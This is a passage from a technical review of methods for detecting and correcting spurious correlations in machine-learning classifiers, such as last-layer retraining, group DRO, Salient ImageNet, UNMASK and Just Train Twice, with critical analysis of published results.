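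Retraining can only use what the earlier layers represent. For the network trained on Waterbirds from scratch, it raised worst-group accuracy to just 53.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images with a simple digit (0 or 1) above a car or a truck, where the vehicle determined the label and the digit matched the label perfectly in training. Retraining did about as well there as it did on a network trained only on the digits, which reached 61.4%.

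### Doubts from skin images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign lesions in their data had a colored patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did, so the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group for validation and testing.

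| Group | ERM | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report an improvement in worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group where ERM did worst. After retraining, the lowest accuracy is 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense improved by 13 points rather than 21.

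They then used heat maps to see which parts of an image activated each feature. Some features responded only to the lesion, and others only to the patch or to irrelevant areas like the edge of the image. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The last layer can only reweight a whole feature, so it can't keep a mixed feature's response to the lesion and discard its response to the patch. The retrained network still used some of these mixed features.

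Heat maps are weak evidence, and Le and colleagues warn that theirs may be inaccurate. But the retrained network recognized 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch and only 85.8% of those without, which also suggests that the patch still affects its predictions. One possible reason is that all the malignant images with patches were artificial. If a pasted patch looks different from a real one, the new last layer could have learned to treat it as a sign of cancer.

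Kirichenko and colleagues also achieved only a partial repair on ImageNet pictures, when they retrained a network's last layer on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds. The network then predicted the background's category instead of the object's in 11.2% of test pictures, down from 14.8%.

### From every example to ten per group

Last-layer retraining needs no group labels for the training data. Other methods use a small set of examples with group labels to predict the labels of the rest. In Spread Spurious Attribute (Nam et al., 2022), a network learns from the labeled examples to recognize the spurious attribute and fills in the missing labels, which are then used for robust training.

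Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, use the predicted probability of each group instead of assigning each picture to the most likely one. If a background is predicted to be water with 70% probability and land with 30%, the picture counts as 0.7 of an example in one group and 0.3 in another. This also suits pictures that show both backgrounds, which they found in Waterbirds.

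They give worst-group accuracy for both methods with different numbers of labels, taking the figures for Spread Spurious Attribute from Nam and colleagues:

| Examples with group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All training and validation examples (group DRO) | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Whole validation set: Nam / Ghosal and Li | 89.0% / 91.0% | 89.8% / 90.0% |
| 10% of the validation set | 88.9% / 90.3% | 90.0% / 90.6% |
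| 5% of the validation set | 87.1% / 89.2% | 86.7% / 89.4% |

For CelebA, the first row uses 182,637 labels and the last uses 988. Ghosal and Li's method did slightly better with the smaller number, but the difference is within the variation between runs. This suggests that more than 99% of the labels did not measurably improve performance.

The curve is flat because gender and background are easy to recognize. A network can learn what men look like from images of men with dark hair, so it needs few images of blond men.

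The Waterbirds figures also benefit from an unusual validation set, in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Five percent of this set is about 60 pictures, and half of them show a bird on the background that is unusual for its type. A random sample of 60 training pictures would contain about three such pictures, and probably no more than one waterbird on land.

In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of labels to ten per group, or 40 images for two classes and a two-valued attribute. They use a network pretrained on a very large collection of images with text to turn each image into a list of numbers. They average the lists of the 20 labeled images that share each attribute value, then assign every other image the value whose average its own list most resembles.

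They tested this on Waterbirds and two medical datasets. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the spurious attribute was the presence of any medical device. In ISIC 2020, the task was to detect skin cancer and the attribute was a ruler in the picture. The predicted attributes had an AUC of 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% on CheXpert and 80.9% on ISIC, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking.

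SpurCon, their full method, uses the predicted attributes to train a small additional network, which brings together images that share a label but differ in the attribute. They also tried a simple linear classifier with and without weights based on the predicted groups. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
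| Same, weighted by predicted groups | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 82.2% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the 40 labels and simple weighting, especially on the X-rays. SpurCon also uses patient identities in the medical data and bird species in Waterbirds. Species is very informative because it determines the label.

The poor results for last-layer retraining are weaker evidence against the method than they seem, because Nadir and colleagues ran it with predicted group labels and an older image network.

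### What the labels cost

These papers mostly measure annotation by the number of labels. Nadir and colleagues don't report how long the annotation took or what it cost. As a rough guide, if an annotator needs ten seconds per picture, labeling all of CelebA's training and validation pictures would take 507 hours, labeling 988 under three hours, and labeling 40 about seven minutes.

However, someone has to find the 40 pictures first. In CheXpert's training and validation data, only 221 of the 17,492 normal scans show a medical device. A doctor who looked through scans at random would need to see about 790 normal scans to find ten with a device, and about 240 scans of collapsed lungs to find ten without one. That is about a thousand scans in total. The doctor could look at fewer if hospital records listed the devices, but then the group labels would largely exist already.

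### Wrong labels

Nadir and colleagues deliberately introduced errors to see how much they would hurt. On the skin images, they corrupted either the hand-made labels or the predicted ones:

| Share of labels made wrong | Worst-group accuracy, errors in hand-made labels | Worst-group accuracy, errors in predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 58.9% | 54.7% |

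Errors in the hand-made labels do less harm because averaging dilutes them. With 20% of the predicted labels wrong, SpurCon scored below the weighted linear classifier's 58.6%. These figures are uncertain, with a standard deviation of about four points between runs. The test set also has only 27 images of malignant lesions with rulers, so one image changes that group's accuracy by almost four points.

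Systematic errors can be much worse. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, study partitions that mix examples which should be in separate groups. A version of their argument with birds has two batches of pictures, each with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds:

| Share of waterbirds | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 50% | 100% |
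| Batch 2 | 0% | 50% |

Suppose group DRO treats each batch as a group and gives the first a weight of a and the second 1 − a. Waterbirds then make up a/2 of the pictures with land backgrounds and (1 + a)/2 of those with water backgrounds. The difference is one half for any a, so no weighting of the batches can remove the link between bird type and background.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately divided CelebA into two groups that didn't match the four true groups, one with no blond men and the other with no blond women. When trained on these two groups, group DRO had 42.9% accuracy in the worst true group, compared with 86.1% when trained on the true groups and 40.1% for ERM. In a less contrived case, they used tweets labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, with the writer's dialect as the spurious attribute. Grouping by dialect alone, instead of by dialect and label, lowered group DRO's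 worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 35.2%, about the same as ERM's 34.3%.

Sagawa and colleagues, however, reported that group DRO can maintain high worst-group accuracy when groups are imperfectly specified. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the harm from imperfect groups depends on which examples are grouped together.

Zhou and colleagues let the weights vary within a group, so that training can emphasize the blond men without also emphasizing everyone grouped with them. This raised worst-group accuracy on this CelebA partition to 82.9%. But they selected their models using the true groups in the validation set, so the method still depended on correct group labels.

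### Attributes that nobody labels

Training with group labels, like measuring worst-group accuracy, misses attributes that nobody recorded. Suppose waterbird photographs tend to be blurrier than landbird photographs, and blur matches the label 90% of the time in each of the four Waterbirds groups. A classifier that relied only on blur would have a worst-group accuracy of 90%, close to the best results in the tables above. Balancing the groups wouldn't weaken the link between blur and the label, because it is equally strong in all of them.

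Recording more attributes helps only up to a point, because each two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups. Ten such attributes and two labels make 2,048 groups, which leaves an average of about two Waterbirds training pictures per group. At ten per group, even SpurCon would need 20,480 annotated pictures. Pictures in which every attribute disagrees with the label also become rarer. If two attributes each disagree with the label in 5% of pictures, independently of each other, both disagree in only 0.25%, or about 12 of the 4,795 training pictures, perhaps three of them waterbirds.

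Letting groups overlap can reduce the number needed. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, annotators labeled each comment as toxic or not and recorded which of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim", it mentions. The standard test uses 16 groups, one for each pair of identity and toxicity label, instead of the 512 needed to cover all combinations. But a classifier could do well in the groups for "female" and "Muslim" while failing on comments that mention Muslim women.

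Zhou and colleagues note that privacy concerns about users' demographic identities can also prevent researchers from collecting group labels. In their experiment on tweets, they took dialect labels from a program that guesses dialect from the text. This avoids asking users, but the guesses correlate closely with users' self-reported race, so the labels still contain much of the same sensitive information.

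## How well can people and language models judge relevance?

Group labels cover only the attributes that somebody thought to record. Another approach is to take the features a trained network has learned and ask people which are relevant to each label. Their answers serve as a substitute for the true labeling function, so it matters how often they are right.

### Salient ImageNet

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) collected such judgments for part of ImageNet. They used a network with adversarial training, which makes it resistant to small changes chosen to fool it. Earlier research had found that single units in these networks often respond to things people can recognize, such as a spider's legs. The network's next-to-last layer produces 2,048 numbers per picture, which Singla and Feizi call neural features.

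They selected the five most important features for each class. The importance of feature j for class i is

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j},$$

where r̄ⱼ(i) is the feature's average value over the training images that the network assigns to class i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the feature in that class's score.

Crowd workers saw two panels for each pair of class and feature. The first had the five pictures with the highest values of the feature, heat maps marking in red where the feature was active, and altered copies that exaggerated whatever the feature responds to. The second described the class with its name, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three pictures. The workers then chose what the red region focused on:

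| Answer | Examples in the instructions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the main object | A cat's whiskers, a lobster's legs | Core |
| A separate object | A tree branch for a bird, graffiti for a freight car | Spurious |
| The background | Water for an albatross, a flower for a bee | Spurious |

Five workers judged each pair and gave reasons for their answers. If most of them chose "separate object" or "background", the feature counted as spurious. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, later repeated the procedure for the rest of ImageNet's classes:

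| Study | Pairs | Core | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 232 classes | 1,160 | 1,000 | 160 |
| Extension, 768 classes | 3,840 | 3,372 | 468 |
| Reported total, 1,000 classes | 5,000 | 4,370 | 630 |

The spurious pairs in the two studies add up to 628, not 630, so one of the counts is slightly wrong. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15, including "seatbelt" and "space bar".

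Workers in the first study earned $0.10 per answer, or about $8 an hour, which implies that each answer took about 45 seconds. At that rate, the 25,000 answers behind the full set of verdicts would cost about $2,500. The total is low because nobody has to label individual pictures. Once workers have judged a feature, its heat maps mark the same region in other pictures of the class.

That only works if the feature responds to the same thing in every picture, so Singla and colleagues ran a second study. They showed workers 15 of the 260 pictures with the highest values of a feature and asked whether the heat maps marked the same thing in all of them. Most workers said yes for 96.48% of the core pairs and 86.83% of the spurious pairs.

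These percentages don't measure how accurate the verdicts are. A feature that always marks a bee's wings would pass the check even if the first group of workers had wrongly called the wings spurious.

Singla and Feizi also added random noise to the spurious regions to test whether an ordinary network uses them. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in any of the core regions, such as the duck's head, reduced it by at most 4.6 points. This is good evidence that the network relies on the water, but the judgment that the water is irrelevant still comes from the workers.

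### Why are a dog's legs relevant?

In their first trials, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Under this definition, workers called limbs spurious for the class "dog", because a dog is still recognizable without visible limbs. Singla and Feizi then redefined core attributes as those that are part of the object, which made limbs core.

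The workers' first answer was based on a reasonable reading of the question. They were presumably thinking of pictures that show the rest of the dog. If a picture shows only the legs, removing them would remove the reason for the label. When the test is to change one feature at a time, one such case is enough to make a feature relevant. Few people would think of such a picture unless somebody pointed it out.

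Majority voting reduces careless mistakes, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding that most workers share. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. Many of the features they flag as spurious would still be core, because spurious features are rare. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 pairs are spurious. The workers would correctly flag about 471 of them, but they would also flag about 261 core features, so more than a third of the flagged features would be core.

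### Relevance and the object's outline

The new definition is easier to apply, but it depends on where the object is rather than on whether a feature is relevant. The two criteria give the same answer in most cases. For example, water is neither part of a duck nor what makes a bird a duck.

Graffiti is harder to judge because it's on the freight car. A heat map that marks the graffiti also marks the car, so the instructions had to specify that graffiti doesn't count as part of the car. They included no similar warning about paint. If every freight car in the training data were red, workers would probably label a feature that responded to red paint as core, even though a car painted blue would still be a freight car.

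A flame is a separate object from a matchstick, so it is spurious under the rule. But Singla and colleagues point out that a bright flame can hide the stick, and the flame is then the best evidence that the stick is there. Some classes don't have a main object. The workers flagged at least one feature for "lakeside", where it isn't obvious what would count as background.

The workers' judgment of a feature also depended on the class. They judged one feature, which probably responds to mountains, to be core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot", so each pair of class and feature needs its own judgment. 1,000 classes and 2,048 features make about two million pairs, and the two studies covered 0.24% of them.

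Some features have no specific location that a heat map could mark. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss signals such as gender or race. In CelebA, for example, the heat map for a feature that responds to gender might highlight the face, and a worker would have little reason to object. A slight blur or a texture spread across the whole picture would be just as hard to notice.

### A second opinion on ImageNet

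Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched ImageNet for "harmful" spurious features, which are enough to trigger a class prediction even when the object is absent. For example, bird feeders are visible in about 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds, and several networks label pictures of feeders "hummingbird" when there is no bird.

They examined combinations of neural features instead of single ones. For each class, they multiplied every feature by its weight in the class's score, then used principal component analysis to find the combinations that vary most among the class's training pictures. This splits the score of class k into a sum,

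$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant},$$

where αₗ is the amount that component l adds to the score or takes away from it.

To visualize a component, they changed a plain gray image to increase αₗ. They did this for 128 components per class and kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person then marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class's object, the five training pictures with the highest αₗ consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps mostly fell outside the object.

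One machine learning researcher went through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 components. A second person checked these and removed 15, which left 322 in 233 classes. This check could not find components that the first labeler had missed.

Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of the spurious features, each from a different class. Salient ImageNet lists no spurious features for 46 of these classes. It misses, for example, feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus leaves for koalas, twigs for indigo buntings, forest for mountain bikes and fishermen for tench.

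These disagreements probably arose more from which features people saw than from their opinions about relevance. Salient ImageNet's instructions include graffiti as an example of something that isn't part of a freight car, so a worker who saw a graffiti feature should have called it spurious. For hummingbirds, the five neural features that Singla and Feizi selected responded to similar pictures, and none isolated the feeder. Yet Neuhaus and colleagues found that the network behind Salient ImageNet also relied on feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus.

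Conversely, Salient ImageNet has spurious features in 357 classes, so Neuhaus and colleagues must have found none in at least 124 of those. Much of this difference is expected, because they looked only for features strong enough to trigger a prediction alone.

They checked their verdicts on real photographs, gathering 75 for each of the 100 features from OpenImages, a collection of nine million pictures. Two people had to agree that each picture contained the spurious feature but not the class's object, and at least two of four networks had to assign it to the class anyway. Because they kept only pictures that networks misclassified, the set can't be used to estimate how often networks make this mistake in general.

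This is still a better test of relevance than the check on Salient ImageNet's heat maps, because it obtains the right answer for inputs that the training set lacks. For example, a picture of a feeder without a hummingbird shouldn't be labeled "hummingbird". But the test only shows that the feature isn't sufficient for the label. It would count a loose feather on the ground as a spurious feature for birds, so a person still has to judge whether the feature belongs to the object.

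### Can explanations reveal a signal nobody suspects?

People often receive a finished network along with tools for explaining its predictions. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these tools would alert someone to a problem they didn't know about.

They worked with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To create a spurious signal, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then measured how often adding the signal to a clean image from another class changed the network's prediction to the class with the signal. They called the network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for all classes and signals.

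They tested several kinds of heat map and two other tools. One scores how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and the other ranks training images by their influence on the prediction.

When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the spurious network's heat maps generally marked it. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But maps from a normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a heat map that marks a tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the heat map methods could reliably detect reliance on blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

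A user who doesn't suspect the hospital tag may look only at explanations of images without one. For these images, the maps from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three methods and 0.75 with the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem. But by their own rule of thumb, the lower values indicate only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. A user with one network still has nothing to compare it with, and unusual maps of images without a tag don't point to the tag as the cause.

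They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
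|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious network. Users must name a concept before they can test it, so concept scores are most useful to someone who already suspects the right one.

People who weren't warned did a little better than the paper's title suggests. When given heat maps or concept scores, they gave the spurious network a median rating one point lower than the normal one. But a rating of 3 is hardly a rejection, and a lower rating doesn't show that the person had identified the signal.

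Even a perfect explanation would show only which signals the network uses. Adebayo and colleagues write that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

### A language model as the judge

*UNMASK* presents a pipeline for text classifiers in which a language model does the work of suspecting features and judging their relevance. It has four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task. It writes a short program for each pattern that checks whether a text contains it.
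2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A second language model rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and a third checks that the label still applies. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls enough, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.
4. The remaining patterns define groups for methods such as last-layer retraining.

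For the sentence pairs in MultiNLI, the first stage produced 625 proposals. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty programs, which left 172, and selected ten. These include well-known suspected features, such as negation as a sign of contradiction and shared words as a sign of entailment. Of two language models trained on MultiNLI, BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label, which combines "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other.

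The verdict that a pattern is spurious comes from the first stage, when a language model decides what the task logically requires. The second stage tests for a link with the label and the third tests whether the classifier uses the pattern, but a core feature should pass both tests. (An optional filter removes patterns found in nearly all examples of a class, on the grounds that they may define it.)

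The third stage is a weak test of relevance, even though the rewritten text has to keep its label. The rewriting model can generate new versions until one is acceptable, so a success shows only that some text without the pattern has the same label, and a relevant word with a good synonym would pass.

People checked parts of the process. The language model that judges whether labels still apply agreed with the human majority on 80.3% of 1,350 difficult sentence pairs, and an audit found that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites had kept their label. These checks support the third stage, but they don't show whether the first stage judges relevance correctly.

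The results for CivilComments, the collection of online comments, suggest that this judgment can go badly wrong. Some of the patterns that the pipeline called spurious signs of toxicity are listed below, with the average fall in BERT's probability of "toxic" after their removal:

| Pattern | Fall in probability |
|---|---|
| Derogatory terms, such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 points |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 points |
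| Terms for sexual orientation | 49.4 points |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 points |
| Interjections | 24.3 points |

Mentioning a religion doesn't make a comment toxic, so group names are a good example of a spurious feature. Insults are a poor example, because calling another person an idiot is a large part of what people mean by a toxic comment. This is true even though a comment can be toxic without the word "idiot", and somebody can quote the word harmlessly.

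A test on film reviews was meant to show that the pipeline can distinguish spurious patterns from relevant ones. The first two stages selected patterns such as "bad" and "worst" for negative reviews, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. *UNMASK* calls this the correct result because these words express the sentiment that the task measures.

But the third stage measures what the classifier uses, and a classifier with 92% accuracy on these reviews almost certainly uses sentiment words. A likelier explanation is that the rewriting model replaced these words with similar ones, which preserved the sentiment. If so, the pipeline cleared the sentiment words because they are easy to replace, which is unrelated to whether they are relevant.

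Better scores after retraining don't validate the verdicts either. On CivilComments, retraining BERT's last layer with the pipeline's groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with human labels. The researchers also tried groups based on the ten single words most strongly linked to the labels. All ten were insults, which are core features, yet treating them as spurious still raised worst-group accuracy to 64.8% on average (standard deviation 6.9 points between runs).

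The score can also hide worse performance on some kinds of comments. With a different training method, a classifier trained using the pipeline's groups was less likely to wrongly flag non-toxic comments about each of the eight recorded identities than one trained using the word-based groups, but more likely to miss toxic comments about them.

### Frequency as a substitute for judgment

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected associations in vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a text. In image search, one use of these models, there may be no correct label to compare with.

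Their method has a captioning model describe every image in a collection. A language model then extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and a clustering program merges synonyms. Next, the model under examination ranks the images for a query. For each item e, such as "smiling" or "tie", the method calculates

$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e),$$

the share of top-ranked captions that mention it minus the share of all captions that do. It reports items for which this difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

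In a collection of face photographs, for example, the query "person" with one of the models produced differences of 18.7 percentage points for "Asian woman", 16.9 for "Asian man" and 12.3 for "smiling".

Parent and colleagues call the over-represented items spurious, but they acknowledge that this pipeline doesn't assess whether an association is harmful or relevant in context.

The verdict is still convincing for the faces, because every picture in the collection shows a person, and smiling doesn't make someone more of a person. Whoever chose the collection had in effect already judged relevance. It's less clear that every difference is spurious for a query such as "TV". If the model ranks clear pictures of televisions first, the word "screen" will be over-represented, but a screen is part of a television.

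The captioning model has biases of its own, and Parent and colleagues offer a proof that these don't reverse the direction of a result. Suppose the captions mention an item in a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that don't. The expected difference is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{observed}}(e)] = (\alpha - \beta)\, \Delta_{\text{true}}(e).$$

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7.

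The proof assumes that α and β are the same for top-ranked pictures as for the whole collection. This assumption could easily fail if the same pictures are clear to both models. Suppose 40% of the people in each set are smiling, and the captions mention 90% of the smiles in top-ranked pictures but only 70% in the whole collection. If the captions never mention a smile that isn't there, the observed shares are 36% and 28%, a difference of 8 percentage points, although the true difference is zero.

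The experiments mostly show that the associations exist, not that they are spurious. On a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 differences had the same sign as on the first, which suggests that they come from the model and not from one set of pictures. Using 16 items per query, a simple classifier could also predict which images would be ranked near the top, with an average AUC of 0.93, but core features would help with that prediction too. On Waterbirds, the captions often mentioned backgrounds such as water, oceans, trees and forests, but judging these irrelevant still requires someone to know that the task is to name the bird.

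### Removing the features people reject

If people have correctly identified a spurious feature inside a network, removing it should correct some mistakes without doing much damage. Neuhaus and colleagues tried this by subtracting the positive contributions of the rejected components, S_k, from each class's score:

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}.$$

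A feeder can then no longer raise the score for "hummingbird" through that component. The method needs no retraining.

They used AUC to measure how well a class's score separated real pictures of its object from pictures with only the spurious feature. Correcting the network in which they had found the components raised its AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. They also transferred the correction to other networks. In one of the more accurate ones, the AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.907 and accuracy stayed at 87.1%.

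Some of the accuracy may have been lost because the network relies less on an object's surroundings, which would be an improvement. The test pictures are cropped, and for classes such as "puck" the object is often outside the frame. A network that labels such a picture "puck" is marked correct for a guess based on the surroundings.

Singla and colleagues used human judgments during training instead. They added noise outside the core regions and discouraged the network from being sensitive to those areas. With the non-core regions corrupted, accuracy was 12 points higher than after ordinary training, and accuracy on normal pictures did not fall.

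Removing suspected patterns was much less successful in a language model. *UNMASK* tested a method that erases the directions in a network's internal representation that correspond to these patterns. On MultiNLI, the method lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points. The patterns included word overlap, which Joshi and colleagues had also found harmful to erase. On CivilComments, however, the same method raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%.

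The results may differ from those on ImageNet partly because one method removes more than the other. Neuhaus and colleagues only stop a component from adding to the score of one class, so the network can still use feeders for anything else. Erasing word overlap prevents the model from using it for any decision, including those where it is relevant.

### Is the length of an answer spurious?

Relevance is hardest to judge when the label is a human preference. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train it on prompts that each have two or more answers and a record of which one people preferred. They then use its scores to train the language model, so any quirk in the reward model can affect how the language model writes.

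*UNMASK* applied the first two stages of its pipeline to RewardBench2, a six-part benchmark of such preferences. It had no reward model to examine, so the results concern only the data. In the "Focus" part, long answers and heavy formatting were signs of a rejected answer. Length was also linked to preference in "Ties", with an odds ratio of 2.0, meaning that it doubled the odds of the associated outcome. A teacherly opening was a sign of a preferred answer in the mathematics part, and headings were linked to preference in the part on factual accuracy.

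The strongest link was in the safety part, where apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and every answer that contained one was preferred. This link doesn't seem wholly spurious, because when a prompt asks for help with something dangerous, refusing is presumably what makes the answer better. The apology may be irrelevant, but a pattern that matches apologetic refusals detects the apology and the refusal together.

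Whether length is relevant depends on how the true labeling function is defined. If it gives whichever answer the annotator picks, and annotators pick long answers because they look thorough, then length is relevant. If it gives the answer they would pick after checking every claim, length may matter only because longer answers tend to contain more useful information. But someone who wants a quick reply has a good reason to care about length itself. The same choice of definition arose with chest X-ray labels.

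Researchers could partly test whether length is relevant by padding a good answer with repetition, separately shortening it without losing information, and asking people to compare the versions. If people preferred the padded answer, most developers would want the reward model to ignore that preference. But if people preferred long answers only when they contained more information, length would be a rough sign of something relevant, and a reward model that ignored length would need to detect the information directly.

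The choice of judges would affect the result. Hurried annotators might reward padding in the experiment for the same reason they rewarded it in the original data. More careful annotators might not, but the developer would first have to decide that the reward model should learn their preferences.

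## Can group labels be inferred when nobody supplies them?

A network's mistakes can reveal minority groups without anyone having to judge a feature. If a network classifies birds by their backgrounds, most of the pictures it gets wrong will be waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Several methods infer group labels this way. Researchers train a network that they expect to rely on the spurious feature, mark the examples it gets wrong, and train another network with more weight on those examples.

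Methods that infer group labels rely on an assumption about training instead of the true labeling function. They usually assume that networks learn spurious features earlier or more easily than core features.

### Just Train Twice

The simplest version, *Just Train Twice*, has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for T epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set E.
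3. Train a new network in which each example in E counts λ times:

$$\min_f \ \ \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell\big(f(x),y\big).$$

Training stops after T epochs because a network trained for long enough may classify every training example correctly, which would leave E empty. The method assumes that after T epochs the network fits the examples that follow the spurious correlation but not the exceptions.

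The paper gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from failure (LfF) | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The CivilComments result is weak evidence that the method found the right groups, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments alone does about as well as group DRO.

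On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of it. The published rates imply roughly this composition:

| Group | Pictures in the error set | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 4 | 0.1% |

More than half of the error set therefore consists of waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation. The paper attributes this to the rarity of waterbirds of any kind in the training data. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so some of the method's benefit comes from correcting an imbalance between labels. Replacing each picture in the set with a random one from the same group made little difference.

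The error set was much less precise on MultiNLI. Only 2.2% of it came from ERM's worst group, neutral sentence pairs with a negation. Most of the extra weight apparently went to sentence pairs that were merely difficult, but worst-group accuracy still rose by almost five points.

### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time. They exaggerate the first one's reliance on easy features by using a different loss, called generalized cross-entropy:

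$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}.$$

Here p_y is the probability the network gives to the recorded label, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies each example's usual influence on training by p_y^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p_y = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence, while one with p_y = 0.1 keeps 20%. Examples the network already gets right therefore dominate its training, and it fits the exceptions even less well by comparison.

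The other network uses the ordinary loss, with a weight on each example of

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where ℓ_B is the loss of the deliberately biased network and ℓ_D is the loss of the network being debiased. If a waterbird on land has losses of 3 and 1, its weight is 0.75. A waterbird on water with losses of 0.1 and 0.4 has a weight of 0.2.

Nam and colleagues tested the idea behind this by swapping the roles of two features. They used colored digits (without the label noise of CMNIST) and photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur. The two features corresponded in 99% of the training images and were unrelated in the test images.

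| What the label records | Spurious attribute | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Color | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Color | Digit | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

A network trained to classify digits by shape was misled by their color, but shape did not mislead a network trained to classify color. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports the same asymmetry in chest X-rays. A network trained to predict a patient's health learned to use the source of the X-ray, while one trained to predict the source showed almost no sign of using health.

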